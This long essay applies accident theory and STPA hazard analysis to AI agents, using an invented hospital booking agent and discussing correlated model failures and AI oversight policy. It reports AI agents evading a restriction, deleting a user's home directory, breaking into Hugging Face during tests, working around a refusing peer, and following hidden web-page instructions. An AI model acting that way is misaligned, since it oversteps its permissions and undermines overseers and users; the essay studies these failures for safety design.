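Some accidents may have given no useful warning because engineers' understanding was wrong. The sociologist John Downer argues this in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010). His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii on 28 April 1988. A flight attendant died and 65 people were injured, but the pilots landed the plane.

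Salt water had crept between the layers of the metal skin. The layers corroded and separated, which strained the rivets and caused cracks. Engineers knew that early 737s could crack, but they believed that inspectors would have plenty of time to find the damage, and that a tear would stay small even if inspectors missed it. Metal straps divided the skin into ten-inch panels, and a growing crack was supposed to turn at a strap, so that a single panel would flap open and let the air out. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, but the missing strip was 216 inches long.

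Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one caused by a belief that proves false even though engineers had good reasons to hold it. He contrasts it with Perrow's normal accident, which depends on a rare coincidence. The same normal accident is therefore unlikely to happen again, and engineers learn little from it about how their materials or designs behave. But a false belief about metal skin affects every aircraft whose design depends on it, so the accident is likely to recur until engineers correct the belief. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative systems, where engineers have more untested beliefs.

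It is hard to show that no organisation could have known better. The NTSB criticised Aloha's maintenance, while the airline replied that it had met all the regulator's requirements. A better-run airline could have flown the same aircraft safely if maintenance was the problem, but well-run airlines would eventually have had similar accidents if the cause was the belief about cracks. One accident is not enough to show which explanation is right. Downer considers it significant that Aloha faced few sanctions, if any, but a regulator may be lenient for other reasons.

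None of the eight cases is a clear example of an epistemic accident. Two began somewhat like one, but a gap in knowledge no longer excuses an organisation once someone there finds evidence that its belief is wrong. A test disproved Thiokol's calculation about the booster joint in 1977, more than eight years before the loss of *Challenger*. OpenAI may have had no good reason in early May 2026 to expect its agents to build a message board, but its staff had seen one by the end of June.

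### The safe systems missing from the comparison

The engineers who argued over *Challenger*'s launch left out the undamaged flights, and disaster researchers have often made a similar mistake by studying mainly failures. Turner studied official inquiries into disasters, and Perrow built his theory mainly from accidents and near accidents. Their cases can show how interactions led to a particular disaster, but not whether complex, tightly coupled systems fail more often than simpler ones.

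Leveson and colleagues tried that comparison with Perrow's chart. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in its most dangerous cell, yet there has never been an accidental nuclear detonation, and airliners seldom crash. Mining is in a safer cell but has historically killed many people. They also cite chemical plant accidents as evidence against Perrow, treating the plants as part of manufacturing, but he had placed chemical plants in the most dangerous cell, so those accidents fit his theory.

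Mining is not a decisive example either. A falling roof can kill a miner without several faults interacting, and Perrow's theory concerns only accidents caused by interacting faults. A fair test would count those accidents and compare systems that can do similar harm.

Perrow admitted a deeper problem in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote. He said he might have judged some systems, such as air traffic control, to be loosely coupled because they had few accidents. If he used accident records to place systems on his chart, the chart cannot explain those records. He suggested using more rigorous definitions and testing the scheme on other systems. Researchers could also ask engineers who do not know a system's accident record to rate its complexity and coupling.

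Researchers can get better evidence by studying success and failure together. Trist's group compared two coal faces with the same cutting machinery, and the Music Lab ran eight copies of one market. Such comparisons would be much harder with reactors.

### The trouble with "inevitable in time"

Even a careful comparison could not refute the claim that a serious accident is inevitable in time, because someone who believes it can answer any clean record by saying that not enough time has passed. If a plant has a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident each year, the chance of at least one is about 63% in 1,000 years and over 99% in 5,000. The same is true of a dam, or of anything else whose risk stays at a fixed level above zero, so the claim doesn't distinguish complex systems from simple ones.

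The claim is also false if the risk keeps falling fast enough. Suppose the yearly chance of an accident starts at 1% and halves every ten years. The expected number of accidents is 0.1 in the first decade, 0.05 in the second, and 0.025 in the third. The total never exceeds about 0.2, and the chance of ever having an accident is only about 18%. Whether accidents are inevitable therefore depends partly on how well people learn from experience.

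### The airline record

Airlines have learned very well, and their record is the strongest evidence against Perrow's pessimism. In 1929 there were 51 fatal commercial aeroplane accidents, about one for every million miles flown, according to Downer's *Book Review* (2017) of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*. At that rate, a modern airliner, which covers a million miles in 2,000 hours at 500 miles an hour, would probably have a fatal accident within its first year or so of service.

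Regulators now commonly require critical aircraft parts to run for an average of at least a billion hours between failures. Downer (2017) writes in *The Aviation Paradox* that jetliners in service appear to be about as reliable as the official calculations predict.

Defenders of the theory can reply that "normal" never meant "frequent", but on that reading the theory is of little use for judging whether a particular aircraft is safe enough to board.

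Downer offers a better answer, accepting the airlines' record but arguing that other industries cannot easily copy it. A billion hours of testing would take a single unit over 114,000 years. Engineers therefore test the parts for much shorter periods and calculate how unlikely several backups are to fail together. Those calculations assume that the tests resemble real use closely enough and that the backups fail independently. Downer argues that nobody can be certain enough of either assumption to justify such extreme predictions.

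In his view, the predictions work for jetliners mainly because manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from aircraft already in service. Reactors are too few and too varied to provide the same experience. For example, 5,000 similar airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulate 15 million hours in that time, while 50 similar reactors running without a break accumulate about 440,000. An industry can also learn from accidents only if the public tolerates them, and few people would accept a series of meltdowns to get better reactors.

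This defence gives up much of Perrow's original claim. It implies that people can make a complex, tightly coupled technology very safe if they have many similar machines, change them slowly and can survive their mistakes. But the defence is easier to test than the original claim, because it suggests that safety should decline when engineers go beyond what they have learned from experience.

The two 737 MAX crashes, in which the new MCAS program played a part, are consistent with that prediction. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing had argued to regulators that the system's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, but the airliner's version differed in important ways, so the tanker's record was a poor guide. Boeing had also failed to tell most pilots about MCAS, so we cannot tell from the crashes how much of the danger came from the change in design.

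Experience doesn't help if people stop applying what they have learned. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer considers this ominous because simple, preventable manufacturing or maintenance errors now rarely endanger flights. The calculation that risk halves every decade assumes that old mistakes like this one do not return.

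## Designing AI systems for failures nobody listed

Airlines became safe by changing slowly and learning from thousands of similar aircraft, but AI companies replace their models several times a year. People who build AI systems therefore have less experience to rely on, and need ways to limit harm from failures nobody has foreseen. Accident theorists have proposed several, though their ideas may not apply to AI.

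### Does accident theory carry over to AI?

In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, Maas (2018) argued that many AI systems could be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear plants. Operators often can't tell why a model produced a given output, so they may not even recognise a near miss. Networked systems can act too fast for anyone to step in. Developers also face deadlines and protect trade secrets, and competitors, especially militaries, are tempted to deploy systems before testing them properly. Maas allowed for exceptions, such as a biased program that advises judges. It can do serious harm, but courts act slowly enough for someone to notice the bias.

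Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, also applied Perrow's chart. They thought AI models were already complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems passed one model's output to another, and they expected this to change. The agents that reached Hugging Face through a shared software service show that it has. Their evidence of complexity is weaker. They cited the 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) of GPT-3, an early language model, but a huge model that only recommends films has few ways to disturb anything else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a better standard by requiring anyone who applies Perrow's theory to an AI system to describe the interactions in that particular system.

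Objections come from opposite sides. Kroll and colleagues think accident theory applies almost unchanged, and reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. In their view, harm comes from how models, people, incentives and institutions interact, and a model's strange behaviour is the kind of surprise that operating systems and databases have always produced.

Other researchers think the theory is incomplete because an AI system, unlike a broken valve, can look for ways around a safeguard. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) combined accident theory with research on AI goals because they thought greater intelligence brought its own risks. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, one developer described an agent that got around a restriction after trying for nearly an hour.

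This difference affects how much a designer can rely on a barrier. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets through. A fault that reaches the barrier once a year will get through about once in a thousand years, but an agent that makes 1,000 independent attempts in an afternoon has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Kroll and colleagues are right that organisations decide what an agent can reach and who monitors it. But their comparison with older software doesn't explain why OpenAI's repair lasted only about a day. Accident theory applies well to the connections and organisations around a model, but failure rates for passive parts don't apply to an agent that keeps trying.

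### A hazard analysis of a hospital booking agent

An invented example shows the steps of STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis. An outpatient department lets an AI agent read patients' messages, send them texts, and book, move or cancel their appointments. The manager wants fewer empty slots.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent:

- L1: A patient comes to harm because treatment starts too late.
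- L2: Someone sees a patient's private information without permission.
- L3: The clinic cannot run as planned.

They then list the hazards that could lead to those losses:

- H1: An urgent patient has no appointment within the doctor's time limit (L1).
- H2: The patient and the calendar have different dates (L1, L3).
- H3: A text to one patient contains information about another (L2).

Each hazard implies a constraint on the system. For H1, every urgent patient must have an appointment within the doctor's time limit. The analysts also require staff to find out within an hour if an urgent patient loses that appointment, and to restore it the same day.

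Next, they draw the control structure.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Sets the agent's goal and permissions; can suspend it | Weekly count of empty slots |
| Booking clerk | Reverses the agent's changes | List of changes at the end of the day |
| Doctor | Decides how urgent each patient is | None when an appointment moves |
| Agent | Books, moves and cancels appointments | The calendar and patients' replies |

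The table shows two gaps. Doctors do not learn when the agent moves their urgent patients, and the manager hears about empty slots but not about delays.

The analysts now check every command for the four ways it could be unsafe. For "move an appointment", they might find these:

| Problem | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing command | The doctor marks a patient as urgent, but the agent leaves the old date | H1 |
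| Unsafe command | The agent moves an urgent patient past the time limit to fill a gap | H1 |
| Wrong order | The agent gives up the old slot before securing a new one | H1 |
| Stopped too soon | The agent changes a whole clinic's dates but texts only half the patients | H2 |

They do the same for people's commands. For example, the manager's order to suspend the agent could come too late. If the agent makes two changes a minute and the clerk sees the list after eight hours, the agent may have made 960 changes by then.

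For each unsafe command, the analysts look for possible causes. The agent might move an urgent patient past the time limit for any of these reasons:

- The doctor wrote the limit in a letter, and the calendar has no field for it.
- The agent copied the calendar in the morning, and the doctor changed the patient's priority at noon.
- The manager told the agent to fill empty slots, and this move fills one.
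- The agent takes silence as consent, but it texted an old phone number.

None of these requires a defective model, so tests of the model alone could miss them all. The analysts then propose design changes:

1. Doctors enter the latest safe date in the calendar, and its software blocks any later one.
2. The calendar keeps the old slot until the patient confirms the new one.
3. The agent can make no more than 20 changes an hour.
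4. The calendar alerts the doctor when an urgent patient's appointment moves.
5. A named clerk on each shift can suspend the agent, and the software then completes or reverses any unfinished move.

The third change limits the agent to 160 changes in eight hours instead of 960. The first change is the most valuable because it works whatever causes the failure. If hidden instructions in a patient's message misled the agent, the calendar would still block the move, even though nobody had listed that cause.

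The new rules can cause problems too. If doctors mark all their patients as urgent to protect them, the agent can hardly move anyone, so the analysts have to repeat the analysis on the revised design. STPA addresses only the losses that the analysts list. If the agent gives free slots to whoever answers a text first, people without mobile phones will wait longer, but the analysts may not look for this unless they have listed unfair access as a loss.

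### What published analyses have found

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company, based on real companies' public documents, whose staff use a coding agent. They used STPA to show how an order to shut down an agent could come too late because an alert was waiting in a queue or approval was slow. They also checked the documents for missing controllers and found a named role that could expand an agent's use but none that could restrict it. The documents mentioned a power to pause without naming who held it, though companies may have settled this internally.

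Their third method is to look for ways ordinary work can weaken safeguards even if nothing breaks. For example, a coding agent writes both the code and the explanation of it. A reviewer who reads the explanation first may check only that the code matches it, even with plenty of time. Over months, the agent's code also becomes part of the standard that staff and automated tests use to judge its later work.

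Such problems arise in the work around a model, so tests of the model's abilities or values would not find them. But Carlucci and colleagues did not observe a real company, so they could not confirm that any of these problems occurs. They also acknowledged that their third method assumes people and machines are doing their best, so it may not cover an agent that deliberately evades monitoring.

How long such an analysis takes depends on its scope. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied STPA and an older method, which lists the ways each part can fail, to image generators. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. A full study of a working hospital would take much longer, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost as the main obstacle to wider use of STPA. It proposes a tool that uses a language model for some of the work. When the tool's designers applied STPA to the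 tool itself, they found new hazards, such as a tampered system description that could steer the analysis.

The results also go out of date. Unlike aircraft software, which stays fixed after certification, AI systems keep changing through retraining, new data and new tools, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out. If the hospital's supplier replaced the model, the department would have to recheck its assumptions about how the agent behaves.

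*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) found that existing versions of STPA did not properly cover a model's training data or inner workings, and proposed an extension. STPA also gives no measure of risk. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) suggested multiplying the usual risk estimate by a number between 0 and 2 that reflects how well the technology, operators and organisation fit together. That number would depend heavily on judgement, and the upper limit seems too low, because an operator who isn't watching the road could easily more than double the risk of a fatal crash.

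### Design measures and their costs

The simplest measure is to give an agent fewer connections and permissions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) recommends giving software only the access it needs and enforcing this with fixed rules at several levels. Written instructions to a model are not enough. A developer in the practitioner study described thousands of sub-agents that lost their instructions when they ran out of memory for them, then deleted a user's home directory.

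Restrictions also make agents less useful. The hospital's agent can't resolve a clash with an X-ray appointment if it can't see the X-ray department's calendar. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that wider access makes agents more capable but conflicts with safety. Some developers knowingly accept the danger. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* quotes one as saying, "For efficiency, we run with our eyes closed."

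Designers can also add slack. Bianchi and colleagues suggested that a car controlled partly by a language model should show a confirmation screen before it acts. This loosens the coupling only if the person thinks before pressing the button. A clerk who takes two minutes to check each change would need more than five hours a day to check 160 changes, and would probably start approving them unread. Requiring confirmation only for urgent patients makes more sense. Limiting how fast the system makes changes takes less effort but can get in the way, for instance when a doctor falls ill and 60 patients need new dates at once.

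Reversible actions give people time to correct mistakes. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) notes that real tools, unlike simulated games, can make irreversible changes. The hospital can restore yesterday's calendar but cannot recall a text message. It could delay the texts for an hour so that staff can catch mistakes first. Keeping the old slot until the patient confirms makes rescheduling reversible, but it may leave that slot empty, which the manager wanted to avoid.

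Backup safeguards for an AI system, like those in other systems, need to fail for different reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how much the conditions under which seven safety techniques fail overlap. Carlucci and colleagues described how an organisation can create a shared weakness. The same policies set an agent's permissions, review rules and alert thresholds, so pressure to work faster may loosen all three at once.

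Extra safeguards can also mislead. Williams and Yampolskiy warned that a tool for explaining an AI system's failures can add to the confusion if its explanations are wrong, as conflicting pressure gauges did at Three Mile Island. The calendar's date limit is a good safeguard because it is simple and does not use the agent's model, but it will also block some moves that a doctor would approve.

Finally, a named person needs the authority to stop the agent. Kroll and colleagues argue that the organisation must agree beforehand to treat a concern as decisive, because allowing people to raise concerns is not enough. The hospital would have to accept some empty slots whenever the clerk stopped the agent for a false alarm. Designers must also decide what happens to unfinished work. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of 61 papers on agent safety, identifies the rules for stopping or handing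 over safely as a recurring gap.

### Products that share a model

If a thousand hospitals use booking agents built on the same model, one flaw could affect them all at once. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan: organisations can each have good reason to choose the same scoring system, yet together end up worse off than if they had used less accurate, independent ones. If every employer uses the same hiring model, an applicant it wrongly rejects has no other employer to try.

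Using several models helps less than one might hope, because different models can fail on the same inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately by 27 people tended to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using AI coding agents built on models from several companies. They tested 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared mistakes came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification that all the agents had received.

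Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while groups of three that followed the majority failed on an average of 131, and about 68% of the groups never failed. But if failures had been independent, a typical group would have failed on fewer than one input (3 × 0.000387² × 1,000,000 ≈ 0.45).

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites another experiment, in which a majority vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. This is a serious problem for companies that use one model to check another. Buying from different suppliers may not solve it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts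 Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

Copies of a single model add even less. If the average correlation between the errors of *N* forecasters is ρ, the group is equivalent to about *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 for agents using the same model. Ten of them are therefore equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters, and adding more copies could never raise that above about 1.5. In a simulated prediction market, ten agents using one model were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

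These are laboratory results, but ordinary software has already failed in this way. In 2024, as Kroll and colleagues describe, a faulty update to a popular security program stopped computers in transport, finance and other essential services.

Shared models also have an advantage, because a supplier that finds a flaw can correct it everywhere. This helps most when the flaw first appears in a few places and does little harm, so hospitals could install a new model in a few departments first. Maas recommended using a variety of AI designs, but a check that does not use AI, such as the calendar's fixed date limit, would be more reliable.

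### Groups of agents

Testing each agent separately is not enough either. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent using the same model. Ten of the 12 tasks asked the AI to advise a business, such as a bank that wanted higher profits, and drew on cases in which US regulators had penalised companies. The other two involved writing software to recommend news and to choose hospital treatments.

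The teams usually served the business goal better than single agents did, but followed the developer's published ethical rules less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's models, the single agent's proposals scored an average of 2.92 points higher than the teams' on a seven-point ethics scale. Some of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and received top marks for it, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals.

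Agents in the teams focused on their own part of a task and overlooked the ethical limits on the whole task. If one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Simple review by other agents did not solve the problem.

Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit conflicts with ethics, so their results can't show how often this happens in ordinary work. Another model graded the business proposals, though human raters who checked 74 of them also found the gap. All five models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

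*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which agents in teams tended to keep to their assigned tasks even when they saw harm they would have tried to prevent if working alone. Keeping to the task is often sensible, since an agent that does whatever it thinks best can be dangerous too. But if every agent keeps to its task, there may be nobody looking after the overall result. The task groups on the conventional longwall had the same problem.

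Agents can also cause harm together through many small actions. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) is about agents whose decisions, each reasonable for the agent making it, add up to overuse of a shared resource. Earlier experiments cited in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that groups can develop a bias that none of their members has alone.

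More communication between agents does not always help, and the problem with OpenAI's test agents was that they communicated too well. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that agents with too little contact may do their job badly, but that agents that rely on one another too closely can spread errors faster.

Suppose the hospital adds a second agent to arrange patients' transport and a third to book interpreters. If the first agent moves an appointment, the other two may each correctly follow the old date, so the patient arrives on the new day without an interpreter. The hospital could have the calendar hold every change until all three bookings match, and send any agent's refusal to a clerk so that the other agents cannot work around it. Both rules would slow bookings. The department would also have to test the three agents together, and again whenever it added another.

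## Overseeing AI when its effects are hard to forecast

A hospital can design its own safeguards around a booking agent, but a regulator has to decide what to require of thousands of organisations, often before anyone knows what a new model will do. The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know which of its effects will be harmful. By the time they know, firms and customers have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive.

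One of his cases was lead in petrol. Oil companies began adding it in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly, and carmakers then designed engines that needed it. The United States began phasing it out in the 1970s, but Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. The case also weakens the dilemma a little, because some doctors warned in the 1920s that the lead would poison people.

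Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct when they turn out badly, since he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. Some AI systems are easier to correct than others. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, but nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded copies of it.

### Forecasts that missed in both directions

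In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao said that the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test for AI, would "resist AIs for several years at least". Kolt and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25% of them, compared with 2% for earlier models. OpenAI reported that score itself, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, later measured about 10% for the version OpenAI released. Even so, in September 2026 Epoch declared the hardest tier saturated because the best model had solved nearly all of it.

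The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects experts' predictions, said in 2026 that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Specialist evaluators have also underestimated it. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a wide range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

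Forecasts of AI's effect on work have more often been too high. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025. Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, which is one part of a radiologist's job.

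Software shows a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but finished releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. This difference between coding and releases could arise if writing code took 36% of the time needed for a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before. Each release would then take 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 = 0.77 of the time it used to, so releases would rise by about 30%.

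People remember striking misses, so these examples don't show how often forecasts of AI fail. They do suggest that a regulator should treat a model's abilities and its effects on society as separate questions, because a good forecast of the abilities could still lead to a bad forecast of the effects.

### The case for acting early

Kolt and colleagues think regulators should be able to act before the evidence is complete. In a pandemic, closing a border may work in the first week but be useless by the tenth, when the facts are much clearer, so the case for a strong measure can weaken as knowledge improves. They also want oversight that can cover very large numbers of users, which may require automated checks because people cannot inspect everything by hand.

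Their second proposal is that rules should adapt. The EU's AI Act, for example, is hard to amend as a whole but includes ways to update some provisions. It does not specify what information would lead the EU to add a use of AI to its high-risk list or remove one. Kolt and colleagues think this vagueness may be an advantage, because a rule written to cover every contingency will miss some.

Finally, they propose requiring less evidence before acting on risks that spread, because the harm from delay can multiply, while the losses from acting early usually only add up. A regulator might tighten a safety standard after interim tests showed a dangerous ability, without waiting for the full study.

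Suppose a flaw may have affected ten firms that use the same trading tool, and each affected firm loses one unit of money. Switching the tool off costs 50 units, now or later. There is a 20% chance that the flaw is real, and six weeks of testing would show whether it is.

- If the number of affected firms doubles every week, it will reach 640. Waiting costs an average of 0.2 × (630 + 50) = 136 units, so it is better to act now and pay 50.
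- If ten more firms are affected each week, the number will reach only 70. Waiting costs an average of 0.2 × (60 + 50) = 22 units, so it is better to wait.

Early action is worthwhile if the chance of a real flaw is above about 7% when the damage keeps doubling, or above about 45% when it grows steadily. But a regulator who acted at 7% would be wrong more than nine times in ten, and firms might soon stop taking the warnings seriously. The regulator would also have to know how the damage spreads, which may be as uncertain as whether the flaw is real.

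Kolt and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act on similar grounds. The Act defines systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", which they say largely ignores how unpredictably harm spreads between connected systems. They are right about failures that nobody could have imagined. But most of the accidents in the earlier cases had some warning, so "reasonably foreseeable" could cover quite a lot if regulators enforced it. The word "actual" also lets regulators respond to a surprise after it happens. A company could hardly comply with a duty to prevent effects that no reasonable person could foresee, but it can still limit what its model can reach.

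### The case for resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, the ability to cope with dangers after they appear. He argued that societies have become safer largely by trying things and correcting the errors, and that a rule forbidding any trial without proof of safety prevents this learning. Money spent against a predicted danger is wasted if a different one arrives. He accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know how to stop it.

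*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies this idea to AI. They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, and think this leaves time to adjust. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, since this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would rather collect better evidence and strengthen defences that apply whichever model an attacker uses.

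Suppose early tests suggest, but don't prove, that a new model can find serious flaws in hospital software.

| | Anticipation | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Delay the release until the company shows that it has controlled the risk | Help hospitals find and repair the flaws, perhaps with the model itself |
| Other measures | Extra safeguards in the model | Backups, incident reports and practice in working without computers |
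| Cost if the warning is false | Everyone waits for a useful model | Hospitals have spent money on repairs, most of which they needed anyway |
| Cost if the warning is true | Little, unless another company releases a similar model | Hospitals that have not made the repairs may suffer attacks |

The two sides disagree mainly about whether society can survive the first failure and has time to learn from it. The case for resilience is stronger where damage is limited and reversible, as in the Hugging Face break-in, where the company could replace its stolen credentials. The case is much weaker for a disease that spreads between people, because deaths can't be reversed. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on slow adoption, but a company can give its own agents a new model the day training ends. The repairs in the hospital example are worth making in either case, and a regulator could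 order them without settling the dispute.

### Reporting and investigating incidents

Both approaches need good information about what goes wrong. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

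In 1976 the US government set up a confidential reporting system for aviation. NASA runs it because NASA, unlike the aviation regulator, does not punish pilots. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system has collected about two million reports. It lets airlines learn from each other's near misses, though nobody can say how many accidents it has prevented, and voluntary reports don't give reliable accident rates.

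Hospitals have had less success. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospital reporting systems captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often did not realise they should report these events.

AI could easily repeat this failure. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that databases of AI incidents are voluntary and seldom contain sensitive details, such as an agent's written reasoning. They propose looking for causes in the system, the context and the agent's cognitive errors. Suppose an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions. The system did not filter what the agent read, the context included a malicious page, and the agent made a cognitive error by mistaking the page's text for a request from its user. To tell these causes apart,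 an investigator would need the agent's activity logs, the system's documentation and information about its tools, so Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep such records.

Some incident reporting is now compulsory. EU rules require companies with the largest models to report incidents immediately, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's law will require a report within 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their agents' attacks before telling the public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

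Reports are more useful if an independent body investigates the serious ones. The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, does not regulate the companies it examines. US law keeps its reports out of damages suits, so that it can look for causes without deciding who should pay. But it can only make recommendations. After a 1969 accident, it first called for automatic controls to prevent train collisions. Congress required them in 2008, after another collision killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

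AI incidents have so far mostly led to company reports, invited reviews and legal action. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Unlike an invited reviewer, a court can compel a company to produce documents. However, employees who fear a lawsuit may be less willing to explain their mistakes.

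### Staged release and safety cases

The vaccine RotaShield shows both the value and the limits of releasing a product in stages. It protected against a stomach virus and went on sale in the United States in 1998. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous bowel blockage, too few to rule out chance. Doctors reported more cases after the launch, officials recommended suspending the vaccine in July 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later estimates put the extra risk of a blockage at roughly one in 10,000.

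A trial of 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including a case of a harm that affects one person in 10,000 (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). A small first release of an AI model can miss rare harms for the same reason, so the company has to keep monitoring the model as more people use it. Staged release also doesn't prevent harm before the first stage, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests.

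A safety case covers that earlier period. It is a structured argument, written by the operator and supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil and gas installation after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator has to think through its own hazards and show that the system is safe, whereas Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe.

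A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers because the people who wrote it assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway". A safety case for an AI model needs a reader willing to reject it. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models, which serve a similar purpose, and METR has reviewed several of them.

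### Auditors inside the companies

Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company they audit chooses and pays them. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning more from consulting for it than from auditing it. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, with factories that had to hire pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of these factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed the assignment, payment and checking of auditors together, the experiment can't show which change mattered most.

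Illinois law requires outside audits of AI developers. Elsewhere in the United States, auditors' access depends largely on what companies offer. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to outside auditors or evaluators but is not legally enforceable.

Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that such evaluators can watch models develop in training, follow decisions and speak directly to employees. It admits that there are no standards yet for what they should see and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Yet Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not depend on the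 company financially, which is harder to guarantee with such a large joint investment.

In October Anthropic gave "employee-like access" to a six-member team from METR, a non-profit. Anthropic can require the team to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

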